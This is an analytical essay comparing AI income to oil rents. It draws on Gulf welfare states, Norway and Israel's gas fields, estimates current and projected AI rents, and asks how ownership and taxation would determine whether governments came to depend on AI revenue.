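Oil autocracies have treated their citizens very differently, which writers on AI sometimes overlook. Eibl and Hertog describe "abject poverty" in Equatorial Guinea and present Oman as its opposite. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) also asserts widespread "abject poverty", but this is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Across the Gulf, more than half of employed citizens have public-sector jobs, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as well paid and as one way of sharing out oil revenue. Gulf citizens also pay little tax. Daoud puts Gulf taxes at less than 5 per cent of GDP, compared with about 25 per cent in advanced economies.

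The other Gulf monarchies reached this arrangement in much the same way as Oman. Arab nationalists and leftists organised against them in the 1950s and 1960s, and the ruling families responded by providing schools, clinics and housing. In 1962 Crown Prince Faisal of Saudi Arabia promised welfare and political reform but delivered only the welfare. The ruler of Dubai liked to quote Faisal's saying that "revolution comes from poverty". Kuwait's ruling family, however, gave some real power to a parliament, perhaps because the family needed foreign support against Iraq.

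These benefits are for citizens. Foreigners do much of the work in the Gulf and make up most of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and governments have tried to put new burdens on them first. Daoud cites Kuwait's plan to raise fuel prices only for expatriates, and Saudi Arabia's crown prince has presented taxes as a way to recover money from foreigners and spend it on Saudis. The Gulf therefore shows that a government funded by rents can keep a favoured group comfortable for decades without giving it much political voice, but not that everyone living under such a government will share in the money.

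### Whether a ruler could take the benefits back

Drago and Laine accept that fear of revolt can produce a welfare state, as it did in Oman, but doubt that this would protect people in an autocracy that lived on AI income. In their view, the ruler would have no more economic reason to invest in people than before and could return to repression. AI surveillance and drones would also give the ruler less reason to fear a revolt.

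Gulf governments paid for their citizens' schooling without coming to depend on taxing them, which is one reason the citizens gained so little power.

The Gulf record gives less support to the idea that rulers withdraw benefits once they feel safe. Oman's left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but the government has kept providing generous services. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, most Gulf rulers increased their handouts, in some cases by as much as 4 per cent of GDP, according to PE Media Network's *Can the Gulf's ruling families survive the post-oil era?* Middle-income Arab governments also made concessions, such as more public jobs and social spending. *The Political Economy of the Arab State* (2026) finds that these concessions soon gave way to austerity, debt crises and more repression, while the Gulf monarchies kept their welfare systems.

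Lack of money thus seems to have ended more of these bargains than lack of fear. Bahrain partly fits this pattern. Its oil rents fell from about 30 per cent of GDP in the early 1990s to less than 10 per cent in the early 2020s, and it was the Gulf monarchy that met the 2011 protests with a military crackdown. But it also has a Sunni ruling family and a Shia majority, and its unrest began well before its oil rents declined. The richer monarchies may face a similar shortage, since Muasher and colleagues (2026) expect in *The Twilight of Oil in an Age of Uncertainty* that falling demand for oil and gas will reduce their revenue over the medium to long term.

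Drago and Laine see a danger in the fact that AI, unlike oil, cannot run out. But a lasting income would also remove the most common reason for cutting benefits. AI income could still collapse if cheap competing models appeared.

Their point about surveillance is stronger, because Gulf rulers have never been sure they could defeat a revolt. Eibl and Hertog note that withdrawing a welfare programme can give opponents something to rally around, so rulers may have kept paying partly out of caution. Oman's planned income tax stalled for years, and the version the government adopted in 2025 applies only to high incomes, at 5 per cent, starting in 2028. A ruler who no longer feared protest would have less reason to be so cautious.

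More repression has not led to less welfare so far. Eibl and Hertog found that repression increased after threats of every kind, including in the oil states that also improved their services. However, these rulers relied on security forces that might defect, so force could not fully replace schools and clinics. Bahrain has tried to reduce the risk of defection by recruiting police abroad.

AI surveillance could also take effect before a serious movement exists. The movements in Eibl and Hertog's study had permanent organisations that could recruit members and learn from failure. If a government could find and break up such groups while they were small, it might never face the pressure that changed Oman. That would matter most in autocracies that have not yet built a welfare state. Where a welfare state already exists, millions of people have benefits to defend, and in a democracy they can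 defend them by voting.

### Norway had its institutions first

Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905. When companies found large amounts of oil off its coast in 1969, it already had a capable civil service with little corruption, working courts and newspapers that scrutinised the government, so nobody had to build them against the wishes of a ruler funded by oil.

The United States, Britain and France also had elections, courts and professional civil services long before they had AI companies. China did not have free elections or independent courts when its AI industry developed, so Norway's experience gives Chinese citizens little reason for optimism. Wiens, Poast and Clark derive the same distinction between democracies and autocracies from existing theories of the resource curse.

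The resemblance to Norway is weaker in other respects. Norway treated its offshore oil as public property from the start and could set terms for oil companies before much money arrived, whereas AI companies were already rich and privately owned when governments began regulating them. Most Norwegians also kept working and paying taxes, so Norway's history doesn't show what happens when a democracy no longer needs its citizens' taxes.

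Institutions that were strong when oil money began to arrive may later weaken. *Resource windfalls, connectivity, and political polarization* (2025) finds that in American states with good communication links, a one-standard-deviation rise in resource windfalls increased hostility between supporters of opposing parties by 4 per cent. The effect is small, but it occurred in an old and rich democracy where private companies produce most of the oil.

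### Private gas owners in Israel

Israel had almost no experience of producing oil or gas when private companies found two large offshore fields, Tamar in 2009 and Leviathan in 2010. The owners were Noble Energy, a Texas company, and its Israeli partner Delek. The government had to decide how to tax and regulate a new and very profitable industry while its owners were already lobbying, as governments must now do with AI. Ariel Paz-Sawicki and Lior Herman studied how the owners influenced those decisions, using 22 interviews with senior officials, regulators and people in the industry, as well as parliamentary records, government documents and news reports. Paz-Sawicki (2026) describes the study in *Can Fossil-Fuel Wealth Weaken Even Strong Democracies?*

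Paz-Sawicki and Herman identified 32 former public officials who had moved into the gas industry. They included three former heads of the competition authority, three officials who had overseen oil and gas, and a former minister of both finance and energy. Some owners of the gas had bought stakes in, or did business with, Israel's two main television channels and several large newspaper groups. The industry advertised in media that supported it and withheld advertising from media that refused to support it.

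The companies fought a tax increase with help from former regulators and from the Obama administration, which intervened on Noble's behalf. Parliament raised the tax anyway in 2011, doubling the public's share of the profits. The government also limited exports to protect the domestic supply.

Competition policy, by contrast, favored the gas companies. David Gilo, the competition commissioner, wanted to break up their control of the gas because it kept electricity prices high. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu sided with the companies, saying that national security required the fields' rapid development. Gilo resigned. Netanyahu planned to override him with a legal exemption, but the economy minister would not sign it. The Daily Beast's *The Curse of Israel’s Undersea Gas El Dorado* reported at the time that Netanyahu then took over the economy ministry, while protesters called the deal robbery.

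Haytayan and Toroskainen describe the dispute in *Case study*. After 11 hearings, a parliamentary committee voted 7 to 6 against using the exemption. The vote was not binding, and Netanyahu signed anyway. Under the agreement, the Natural Gas Framework of 2015, the same owners kept about 90 per cent of the gas. Opposition parties and civic groups challenged the deal in the High Court, which suspended it in March 2016, objecting in particular to a clause that would have fixed the rules for ten years. In May the government approved a revised version that lowered the gas price and required the companies to sell some of their other assets.

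Close observers have judged these events very differently. The journalist Amiram Barkat criticised the government for lacking a long-term energy policy, but called the framework an excellent example of democratic and even-handed decision-making in *From Fantasy to Heated Debate, From Disenchantment to Acceptance* (2016). Paz-Sawicki thinks the framework set a precedent for overriding independent officials, several of whom lost their posts after opposing it. One interviewee called it a "small crack" that later spread through the civil service.

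Israeli democracy did weaken in the following years. The government that Netanyahu formed in 2022 tried to limit the power of the courts, and V-Dem downgraded the country from a liberal to an electoral democracy in 2023. *Israel’s Slide into Competitive Authoritarianism* (2026) concludes that Israel is no longer a democracy.

Paz-Sawicki and Herman hypothesize that gas made existing problems worse, and they name the occupation of the Palestinians, rising ultra-nationalism and powerful religious institutions as other causes. Evidence from one country cannot show what would have happened without the gas. The figure of 32 officials is also hard to interpret without knowing how many former officials join banks or defence companies.

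The evidence is stronger that the owners influenced particular decisions. Resource rents made up only 0.3 per cent of Israel's GDP in 2015, and the Leviathan gas field had not yet started production. The rentier effect could hardly have begun, but the expected profits were already large enough for the companies to fight over the rules and for a prime minister to override his own regulator. AI companies, which also lobby and hire former officials, could likewise influence decisions without any government coming to depend on their taxes.

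## Economic measurement: how large AI rents are

Israel's gas companies influenced policy when resource rents were only 0.3 per cent of the country's GDP. AI rents in the United States have probably passed that level already. They are still much too small to fund the federal government, and most of the identifiable rent goes to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

### Investment, revenue and profit

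People who disagree about whether AI income is enormous or negligible are often talking about different things. Investment is what companies spend on chips, data centres and training in the hope of later income. Revenue is what customers pay them. Profit is what remains after costs, and rent is the part of profit beyond the ordinary return that investors need. Users also get value they do not pay for, because a service is free or because they would have paid more for it.

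Revenue is the easiest figure to find. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion a year in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. OpenAI accounted for just over $40 billion and Anthropic for $65 billion. These are run rates, which extrapolate recent sales to a full year. The companies also count sales through cloud platforms differently, with OpenAI recording only the share it receives and Anthropic recording the full price.

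Anthropic has since published figures as it prepares to sell shares to the public. Its revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts its run rate a month later at $81 billion. That figure is based on the latest month of a fast-growing company, so it doesn't show what the company earned over a full year.

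Despite these sales, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one. The company mainly blamed the $5.0 billion it spent on compute rented at short notice, along with $2.0 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but Sacra, which analyses private companies, attributes $21.9 billion of that to changes in the value of financial instruments such as convertible notes, and those changes are unrelated to the cost of providing AI.

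Nvidia, by contrast, made an operating profit of $77.5 billion and a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026.

Much of Nvidia's revenue is other companies' investment. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates American investment in data centres by adding up spending on computers above its earlier trend, data-centre construction, and networking equipment. Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of the scale of this investment. Its data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter, or $430 billion at an annual rate, about 1.4 per cent of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion. That figure includes some chips that went abroad, but leaves out buildings, power supplies and chips from other makers.

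Later revenue has to repay investment in AI, so high investment is not evidence of high rent. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) compares several independent estimates, which suggest that companies will need an extra $2.4 to $3.0 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030 to justify their spending. That is five or six times their current AI revenue, even broadly defined. Bernstein and Cummings expect AI to generate trillions of dollars of profit eventually, but too late for many of today's investors.

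### "AI GDP" and the value users do not pay for

National statistics count AI under software, cloud computing and many other industries. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) try to measure it with a single number. They imagine that all American AI computing takes place on a separate island. The island's "AI GDP" is what it produces for sale or invests in new models, minus the electricity and labour it buys from everyone else.

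The estimate starts with the electricity that AI data centres use, converts it into the hours of chip time it could power, and values those hours at market rental prices. This gives $219 billion of computing in 2025. The estimate assumes that half of this went into research and training, which it counts as investment, and half into serving customers. It adds 50 per cent to the second half for the value of the models and software, which brings the total to $274 billion. Subtracting about $12 billion for electricity and $11 billion for labour leaves an AI GDP of $251 billion, or about 0.8 per cent of US GDP.

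AI GDP is not rent either, because Korinek and McKelvey do not subtract the cost of the chips. Most of the rental value they count may only repay companies for the chips they bought. They also value training at the cost of the computing, even if nobody ever pays to use the resulting model. The even split and the 50 per cent markup are rough assumptions.

Their paper is more informative about the gains that companies fail to collect. For a model of given ability, the price of a token of text has been falling by about 97 per cent a year. Models now give longer answers, so the price of a given result has been falling more slowly, by about 94 per cent a year. AI GDP in dollars grew by 145 per cent in 2025, but after adjusting for quality it grew by more than 2,600 per cent.

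Much of this gap is a benefit to users, but nobody knows its dollar value, because the adjustment relies on test scores and a model that scores twice as high may not be twice as useful at work. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that US growth in 2025 would have been about 4 percentage points higher if the whole improvement had passed into final goods and services, which they treat as an upper bound. A government cannot tax this benefit the way it taxes oil profits, because no company receives it.

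### Counting each dollar once

Anthropic buys computing from cloud companies, which buy chips from Nvidia. Sacra calculates that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, so it spent about $58 of every $100 in revenue on them. That $58 appears again in the cloud companies' revenue, and part of it appears a third time in Nvidia's. Adding up the companies' profits instead of their revenues avoids this double counting, because each company subtracts what it pays the others.

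OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together have annualised revenues of about $570 billion, equivalent to 1.9 per cent of US GDP. Nvidia's annualised operating profit is $310 billion. Data-centre sales made up 93 per cent of its revenue, so they generated about $290 billion of that profit if they were as profitable as the rest of the business. Anthropic made a small operating loss, so it adds nothing to this profit. OpenAI probably adds nothing either, because Bernstein and Cummings report that it lost $1.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025.

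This leaves about $290 billion, or just under 1 per cent of US GDP. The figure overstates Nvidia's rent, because some of the profit is an ordinary return on the company's capital and years of research. But it leaves out other chip makers and the cloud companies, whose AI profits are hard to separate from the rest of their business.

The World Bank can estimate oil rents much more directly, from prices, average production costs and quantities, as Our World in Data's *Natural resource rents* (2026) explains. The series ends in 2021, although the World Bank's data were updated in February 2026. The table uses the 2021 figures from *Oil revenue*, except for Kuwait, which has no figure for that year. Kuwait's figure is for 2019 and comes from IndexMundi's *Oil rents (% of GDP)*. The last column converts each share of GDP into dollars for a $30 trillion economy.

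| | Share of GDP | Same share of a $30 trillion economy |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, oil rents | 42.8% | $12.8 trillion |
| Kuwait, oil rents (2019) | 42.1% | $12.6 trillion |
| Saudi Arabia, oil rents | 23.7% | $7.1 trillion |
| Norway, oil rents | 6.1% | $1.8 trillion |
| United States, oil rents | 0.6% | $0.2 trillion |
| United States, Nvidia's data-centre profit (2026) | about 1% | $0.3 trillion |

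One company's AI profits are already larger, relative to the American economy, than US oil rents were in 2021. They would have to grow about sixfold to match oil rents' share of the economy in Norway and about 25-fold to match that share in Saudi Arabia. Judging by Ross's estimates for oil, AI rents at their current size would do little harm to democracy in a country as rich as the United States.

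Nvidia's profit also differs from an oil rent in where the money comes from. Oil rent comes out of what the people who burn oil pay for it. You and Bye cite an estimate that customers spend nearly $200 billion a year on generative AI, which is less than half of Nvidia's yearly sales. Cloud companies and investors cover much of the difference because they expect more customers later. If those customers never come, a large part of Nvidia's profit will have been a transfer from investors rather than income that AI produced. Subtracting the buyers' losses could then reduce the rent of the industry as a whole to nothing. Comparing the $200 billion with Nvidia's yearly sales somewhat overstates the gap, because chips last for several years and some of them run search engines and advertising, which the $200 billion may not include.

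### When AI income becomes rent

Suppose a worker charges $50 to check a contract, and an AI system can do it equally well at a cost of $5, including an ordinary return on the chips. If only one company has a good enough model, it can charge just under $50 and earn a rent of nearly $45. If several companies do, they will undercut each other until the price approaches $5, and customers will keep nearly all of the $45.

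A shortage of chips changes this result. When there are many good models but too little compute to run them, AI companies bid against each other for chips, and the owners of the chips collect much of the $45. Nvidia and the companies that supply Anthropic's compute seem to be in this position. Nvidia's gross margin is 74.8 per cent, so about $25 of every $100 in sales pays for making the products. Anthropic disclosed that compute rented at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long-term contracts.

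Free models do not remove that kind of rent, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model still needs chips and electricity to run it. Cheaper models might increase the total rent of chip owners by encouraging people to use more AI. More chip factories or better rival chips would reduce it. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71 and 72 per cent next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), though one quarter's forecast is weak evidence that the shortage is ending.

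Competition is more visible among the companies that make models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Greater use more than made up for this, and revenue rose by 47 per cent. Bernstein and Cummings also point to large firms such as AT&T that are moving some work to open-weight models.

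Alvin Wang Graylin, who has worked in the computer industry for 35 years, argues in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (2026) that competition will pass most of the gains from AI to people outside the company that builds it. The first company to build AI as capable as people, he argues, will not be able to keep the wages it saves its customers. He writes that if AI let bakeries make ten times as much bread, the price of a $4 loaf would fall towards 40 cents. He also cites a study he co-wrote of 51 companies using AI. Where AI agents worked on their own and passed only difficult cases to people, the median gain in productivity was 71 per cent, and the companies using the AI kept that gain.

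The 51 companies were all chosen as successes, so their gains are probably larger than usual. Graylin's historical example, Cisco, is also less decisive than he suggests. Cisco sold the equipment the internet ran on, and its shares fell by more than 86 per cent after the crash of 2000, but its revenue kept growing and its profits recovered. The example shows that investors had paid too much for Cisco's shares, not that competition had destroyed its profits.

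Customers may also stay with a supplier that no longer has the best model. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that a lead on technical tests has a half-life of 6 to 12 months, while switching costs last longer. Anthropic's coding tool had 54 per cent of the business market, and many businesses had built it into the systems they use to test and release software. A rival would need to be much cheaper or better to make replacing it worthwhile.

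Korinek and McKelvey see another limit. AI companies currently compete mostly with last year's AI, which keeps prices falling. If AI becomes a close substitute for workers, buyers may compare its price with wages instead, and prices could fall more slowly or rise. In the contract example, prices could stay near $50 while there is too little compute to check everyone's contracts.

Competition among AI companies is a safeguard against the rentier effect, but how much people benefit from it depends on whether they still have an income. A dismissed office worker gains little from cheap legal advice if she cannot afford housing, and AI may lower the price of housing much less than the price of legal advice. Competition also would not restore the bargaining power she had as a worker.

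### Scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026) is the most detailed recent projection. Published by the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI company, it sets out three possible paths for the US economy without attaching probabilities to them. In the modest scenario, AI is about as important as the internet was. In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most of that work without it. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's knowledge work, nearly always without human help, and creates no new tasks for people.

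The table combines their results with the dollar figures in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model. The figure for GDP without AI and the capital income in dollars follow from the published percentages.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP in 2025 prices | $33.5 trillion | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
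| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Share going to labour | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Share going to capital | 40.0% | 40.6% | 43.9% | 54.8% |
| Capital income | $13.4 trillion | $13.8 trillion | $15.9 trillion | $24.3 trillion |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Labour income is about $20 trillion in every column. In the extreme scenario, nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital, who receive $10.9 trillion more than they would without AI. That is a quarter of GDP, about the same as oil's share of Saudi Arabia's GDP.

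Most of this extra income is the return companies need on the capital they have added, rather than rent. In the extreme scenario, they have built 56 per cent more capital. At the rate of return capital earns without AI, this larger stock would bring in about $20.9 trillion. The remaining $3.4 trillion, or 8 per cent of GDP, is rent, which arises because capital is scarce and earns more than usual. On this rough calculation, AI rents would be slightly larger than Norway's oil rents as a share of GDP, and much smaller than Saudi Arabia's.

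The true figure could be higher, because Korinek and colleagues assume perfect competition, which leaves out the profits of a company with the only good AI model or the best chips. It could also be lower, because investors would demand some of the higher return before they supplied so much extra capital. The $3.4 trillion would go to owners of all kinds of machines and buildings, because the economic model does not separate compute from other capital.

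Even the extreme scenario falls well short of labour-replacing AI. It leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so displaced knowledge workers can move into jobs such as nursing and electrical work. Pay in knowledge work is 11.5 per cent lower than without AI, but pay in other jobs is 34 per cent higher. A government could still tax $20 trillion of labour income and would have good reason to care whether people worked.

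Korinek and colleagues add that in standard economic models, the high return on capital does not last. Companies keep building machines until the return is back to normal, and the gains go to workers because machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. If machines could do those tasks too, a worker could not charge more than a machine costs. An Anthropic policy paper (2026) acknowledges this possibility and mentions economists' scenarios in which output doubles but wages collapse.

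In that world, owners could receive nearly all income while earning very little rent. If data centres and robots were easy to build, competition would hold their owners to an ordinary return, even though the machines had replaced the workers. Heavy taxes on that return, unlike taxes on an oil rent, would discourage people from building new data centres. A state could therefore lose its wage taxes without gaining anything as easy to tax as oil.

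Fortune's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) also criticises the model behind the scenarios for calculating how much the economy could produce without accounting for whether people who had lost their jobs could buy it. Some economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment, and more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

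Most forecasters expect growth well below the extreme scenario's 15 per cent, even if AI becomes very capable. Graylin cites a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who asked economists, AI company employees and others how fast the economy would grow if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical work by 2030. The AI experts' median forecast was 5.3 per cent a year until 2050, and the economists' was 3.5 per cent.

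### Taking over the wage bill

Labour-replacing AI could yield much larger rents than oil. Oil rents cannot exceed what buyers spend on oil, whereas AI rents could include what employers now spend on workers. At 60 per cent of GDP, American labour income is about $18 trillion a year. Graylin puts the pay of white-collar workers alone at about $9 trillion in the United States and $30 trillion worldwide. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, told investors that its potential markets were worth $28.5 trillion, and Graylin infers that much of this must be wages the company hopes to replace.

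Suppose AI did all American white-collar work at a tenth of the present cost. If AI owners could still charge what the workers had charged, they would earn a rent of $8.1 trillion, or 27 per cent of today's GDP, which is a larger share than Saudi Arabia's oil rents make up of its GDP. If competition brought prices down to cost, the rent would be zero and customers would save the whole $8.1 trillion. The AI is equally capable in both cases, so its capabilities alone are a poor guide to the size of the rent.

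Replacing all paid work on the same terms would yield a rent of up to $16.2 trillion, or 54 per cent of GDP. This would be a larger share of GDP than oil rents were in Iraq in 2021 or Kuwait in 2019. Oil rents have sometimes been higher, and IndexMundi's *Kuwait* puts them at 73 per cent of GDP in 1974. But Kuwait had a tiny population selling to the whole world, and no country as large as the United States has ever had rents close to this scale.

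AI rents would also come from more industries than oil rents do, potentially including law, medicine, software and eventually construction. More importantly, they would come at the expense of wages, so the main alternative source of revenue would shrink as rents grew. Oil states have never faced that combination, which could make a government dependent on rents at a lower rent share than the oil record suggests.

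### How long the income lasts

Oil income is unstable. Kuwait's oil rents fell from 73 per cent of GDP in 1974 to 9 per cent in 1991, when the Iraqi occupation had just ended and many of the country's wells were on fire. By 2019 they had risen to 42 per cent.

A country can lose its AI rents even though AI does not run out as oil does, because models go out of date and chips wear out. If a technical lead has a half-life of nine months, the middle of PitchBook's range, only about a sixth of it would be left after two years. A government that lived on AI income would have to make sure that someone kept investing. As long as this investment required talented researchers and foreign suppliers, the government would have a reason to treat them well.

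AI income could also fall more abruptly than oil income. An oil producer whose wells are already running can often cover its costs at a much lower price. Anthropic, by contrast, has promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and expects half of that to fall due by the end of 2030. About $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026, or 87 per cent of its October run rate. Some contracts require it to pay for computing even if it does not use it. If sales stopped growing and then fell by a fifth, revenue would not cover the payments due that year, even before salaries.

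AI rents could also grow. You and Bye point out that if the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They do not consider this a reasonable forecast. New industries normally slow down as they grow, and much of the latest growth may come from a single product, the coding agent. But each improvement in AI could open up another kind of work before competition had eroded the profits from the last one. Rents might then keep growing even if no company's lead lasted long.

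If AI rents did fade, citizens might gain less political influence than Andersen and colleagues found in oil states with falling production. Those oil states could go back to taxing workers, but cheaper AI would not bring back the jobs it had replaced. A government that lost its AI rents would have to tax land, consumption or the ordinary profits of data centres, and it would not need its citizens' labour any more than before.

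## Ownership and tax records: who receives the income from AI

Private shareholders own nearly all of the American AI industry, so the government receives AI income mainly through taxes. Most large oil exporters have relied on state ownership since the nationalisations of the 1970s. The Saudi state and its investment fund hold more than 97 per cent of Saudi Aramco. Even in Norway, where private companies also produce oil, the state owns 67 per cent of the largest producer, Equinor.

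### The owners of the AI industry

Nvidia, which earns most of the identifiable AI rent, has millions of part-owners. Its founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, holds between 3 and 4 per cent of the shares. The fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock hold roughly 15 per cent, much of it for people saving for retirement, and Norway's oil fund holds more than 1 per cent.

Many households own shares, but the income is spread very unevenly among them. According to Federal Reserve data, the richest tenth of American households own nearly 90 per cent of the shares held by households, while the poorer half own about 1 per cent. An office worker who lost her job to AI would usually recover very little of her lost wages from any shares she owned.

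Most shareholders also have little control. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta but casts roughly 60 per cent of the votes, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin control just over half of the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of it, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation 26 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. OpenAI has sold more shares since, so Microsoft's and the foundation's percentages have probably fallen. Amazon and Google are large shareholders in Anthropic, and state funds from Singapore and Qatar have also invested in it.

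China's AI industry is closer to state ownership. State funds are major shareholders in SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer. The government also owns 1 per cent of a subsidiary of ByteDance, which created TikTok, and this stake gives it a seat on the subsidiary's board. DeepSeek, however, grew out of a private hedge fund. The Chinese government can put pressure on private companies without owning them, so its shareholdings understate its influence.

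Gulf rulers are investing oil money in AI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Saudi Arabia's investment fund controls the AI company Humain. Dividends from American AI companies would fit Beblawi's definition of rent better than most AI income, because they would come from abroad and go directly to the state.

### How much AI income would make a government dependent

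The same AI rent could supply half of one government's revenue and a tenth of another's, depending on who owns the companies. The US federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, just over 17 per cent of GDP, and the Congressional Budget Office expected about 17.5 per cent for 2026. If the state owned the AI industry and kept all the rent, rents of 8.5 per cent of GDP would supply half of federal revenue. If private owners received the rent and paid the present 21 per cent corporate tax on it, rents would have to reach 8.5 ÷ 0.21, or about 40 per cent of GDP, to supply the same amount. Oil rents were close to that share of GDP in Iraq in 2021 and Kuwait in 2019.

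The table adds two cases in between. In one, the government owns half the shares, so it would get 21 cents of each dollar of rent in tax and half of the remaining 79 cents, or 60.5 cents in total. The other uses Norway's 78 per cent tax on oil company profits. The third column uses Drago and Laine's figure for the share of Norway's revenue that comes from oil.

| How the government gets the rent | Its share of each dollar | AI rents needed for 30% of federal revenue | AI rents needed for 50% |
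|---|---|---|---|
| 21% tax | 21% | 24.3% of GDP | 40.5% of GDP |
| 21% tax and half the shares | 60.5% | 8.4% | 14.0% |
| 78% tax | 78% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Full ownership | 100% | 5.1% | 8.5% |

A high enough tax on rents therefore affects the budget in nearly the same way as state ownership. Private ownership keeps a government from depending on AI rents only while the tax rate is low or the rents are small.

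In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, rents come to about 8 per cent of GDP. If federal revenue were still 17 per cent of GDP, a 21 per cent tax on those rents would supply less than a tenth of that revenue. If the government owned all the assets earning the rents, they would supply about 45 per cent.

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) puts the combined revenue of federal, state and local governments in the United States at about 25 per cent of GDP. To supply half of that, AI rents would have to reach about 60 per cent of GDP if taxed at 21 per cent, or 12.5 per cent under full public ownership.

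All these figures assume that total revenue does not fall. Suppose instead that wages collapsed and taxes on everything except AI raised only 4 per cent of GDP. A 21 per cent tax on AI rents worth 19 per cent of GDP would raise the same amount. The federal government would then depend on AI for half its revenue, but it would collect only 8 per cent of GDP in total, less than half of what it collects today. Its citizens could lose their leverage as taxpayers without getting the generous services that many Gulf citizens receive.

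### What government accounts show

Drago and Laine's test is the share of revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies. By that test, the United States depends far less on AI than Norway does on oil. In the 2025 fiscal year, individual income taxes supplied about 51 per cent of US federal revenue, payroll taxes 33 per cent and corporate taxes only 9 per cent. In the average OECD country, corporate taxes made up about 12 per cent of tax revenue in 2023.

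Most of that corporate tax does not come from AI. If Nvidia paid 21 per cent on its whole annualised operating profit of $310 billion, the tax would be $65 billion, a little over 1 per cent of federal revenue. It will owe less because it can claim deductions and books some of its profit abroad.

Corporate tax is an incomplete measure, though. When AI shares rise, investors pay tax on their gains and employees pay tax on shares they received as pay, and the government counts both as individual income tax. It could come to rely on a fairly small number of AI shareholders and engineers while still appearing, in its accounts, to rely on ordinary people's earnings. Dividends from shares the government owns would not be counted as taxes at all. Drago and Laine's measure would be more useful if it included these sources and separated taxes on wages from taxes on gains.

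### Taxes when few people work

Korinek and Lockwood describe two stages in which AI could erode today's tax system. In the first, AI and robots do nearly all the work, but people own the machines and spend most of the income. In the second, AI systems also absorb a growing share of what the economy produces, so less of it reaches human consumers.

They first work out how much a government can raise from taxes on labour. In their model, the maximum as a share of GDP is

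s ÷ (1 + e × s)

where s is labour's share of GDP, and e measures how strongly people cut their hours when they keep less of their pay. The tax rate that raises this maximum is 1 ÷ (1 + e × s). As s approaches zero, so does the revenue, even though the best rate approaches 100 per cent.

If e is 0.5, a plausible value chosen for illustration, taxes on labour can raise at most 46 per cent of GDP when labour gets 60 per cent of GDP, roughly its current share. When labour gets 45 per cent, as in the extreme scenario for 2030, the maximum is still 37 per cent. It drops to 18 per cent when labour gets 20 per cent. That would just about pay for today's federal government, but workers would have to pay 91 per cent of their wages in tax. Taxes on labour are therefore unlikely to fail this decade, though they could fail later if AI took over most of the remaining work.

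For the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption. AI owners pay a consumption tax when they spend their profits, and it doesn't make saving less attractive. They calculate that a tax of about 37.5 per cent on everything people buy could replace all current American taxes. Someone with $100 to spend could then buy goods worth about $73 before tax, wherever the $100 came from.

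Taxes on AI services could be part of this system if they applied only to household purchases. Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing AI that companies use in production, or chips and data centres, because this would discourage investment. They make an exception for rents, provided the government can tell them apart from ordinary profit.

People would still pay tax under this system whenever they shopped, which might keep some of them interested in how the government used the money. American shops usually add sales tax at the till, where customers can see it. But many customers might be spending money the government had given them. If it paid someone $20,000 a year and she spent all of it, about $5,500 would come back as consumption tax. The accounts would show her as a taxpayer, although she would cost the government $14,500 overall. Tax on spending by people who owned AI would fund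 her income. She also couldn't put much pressure on the government by refusing to spend, because she would need to buy food long before the lost tax left the government short of money.

Even consumption taxes bring in little in the second stage. Suppose an AI business earns $10 billion, its owner buys $10 million worth of goods, and the business invests the rest in new data centres. A 37.5 per cent consumption tax would raise $3.75 million, less than 0.04 per cent of what the business earned. Korinek and Lockwood therefore propose taxing the capital of such businesses directly each year. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow.

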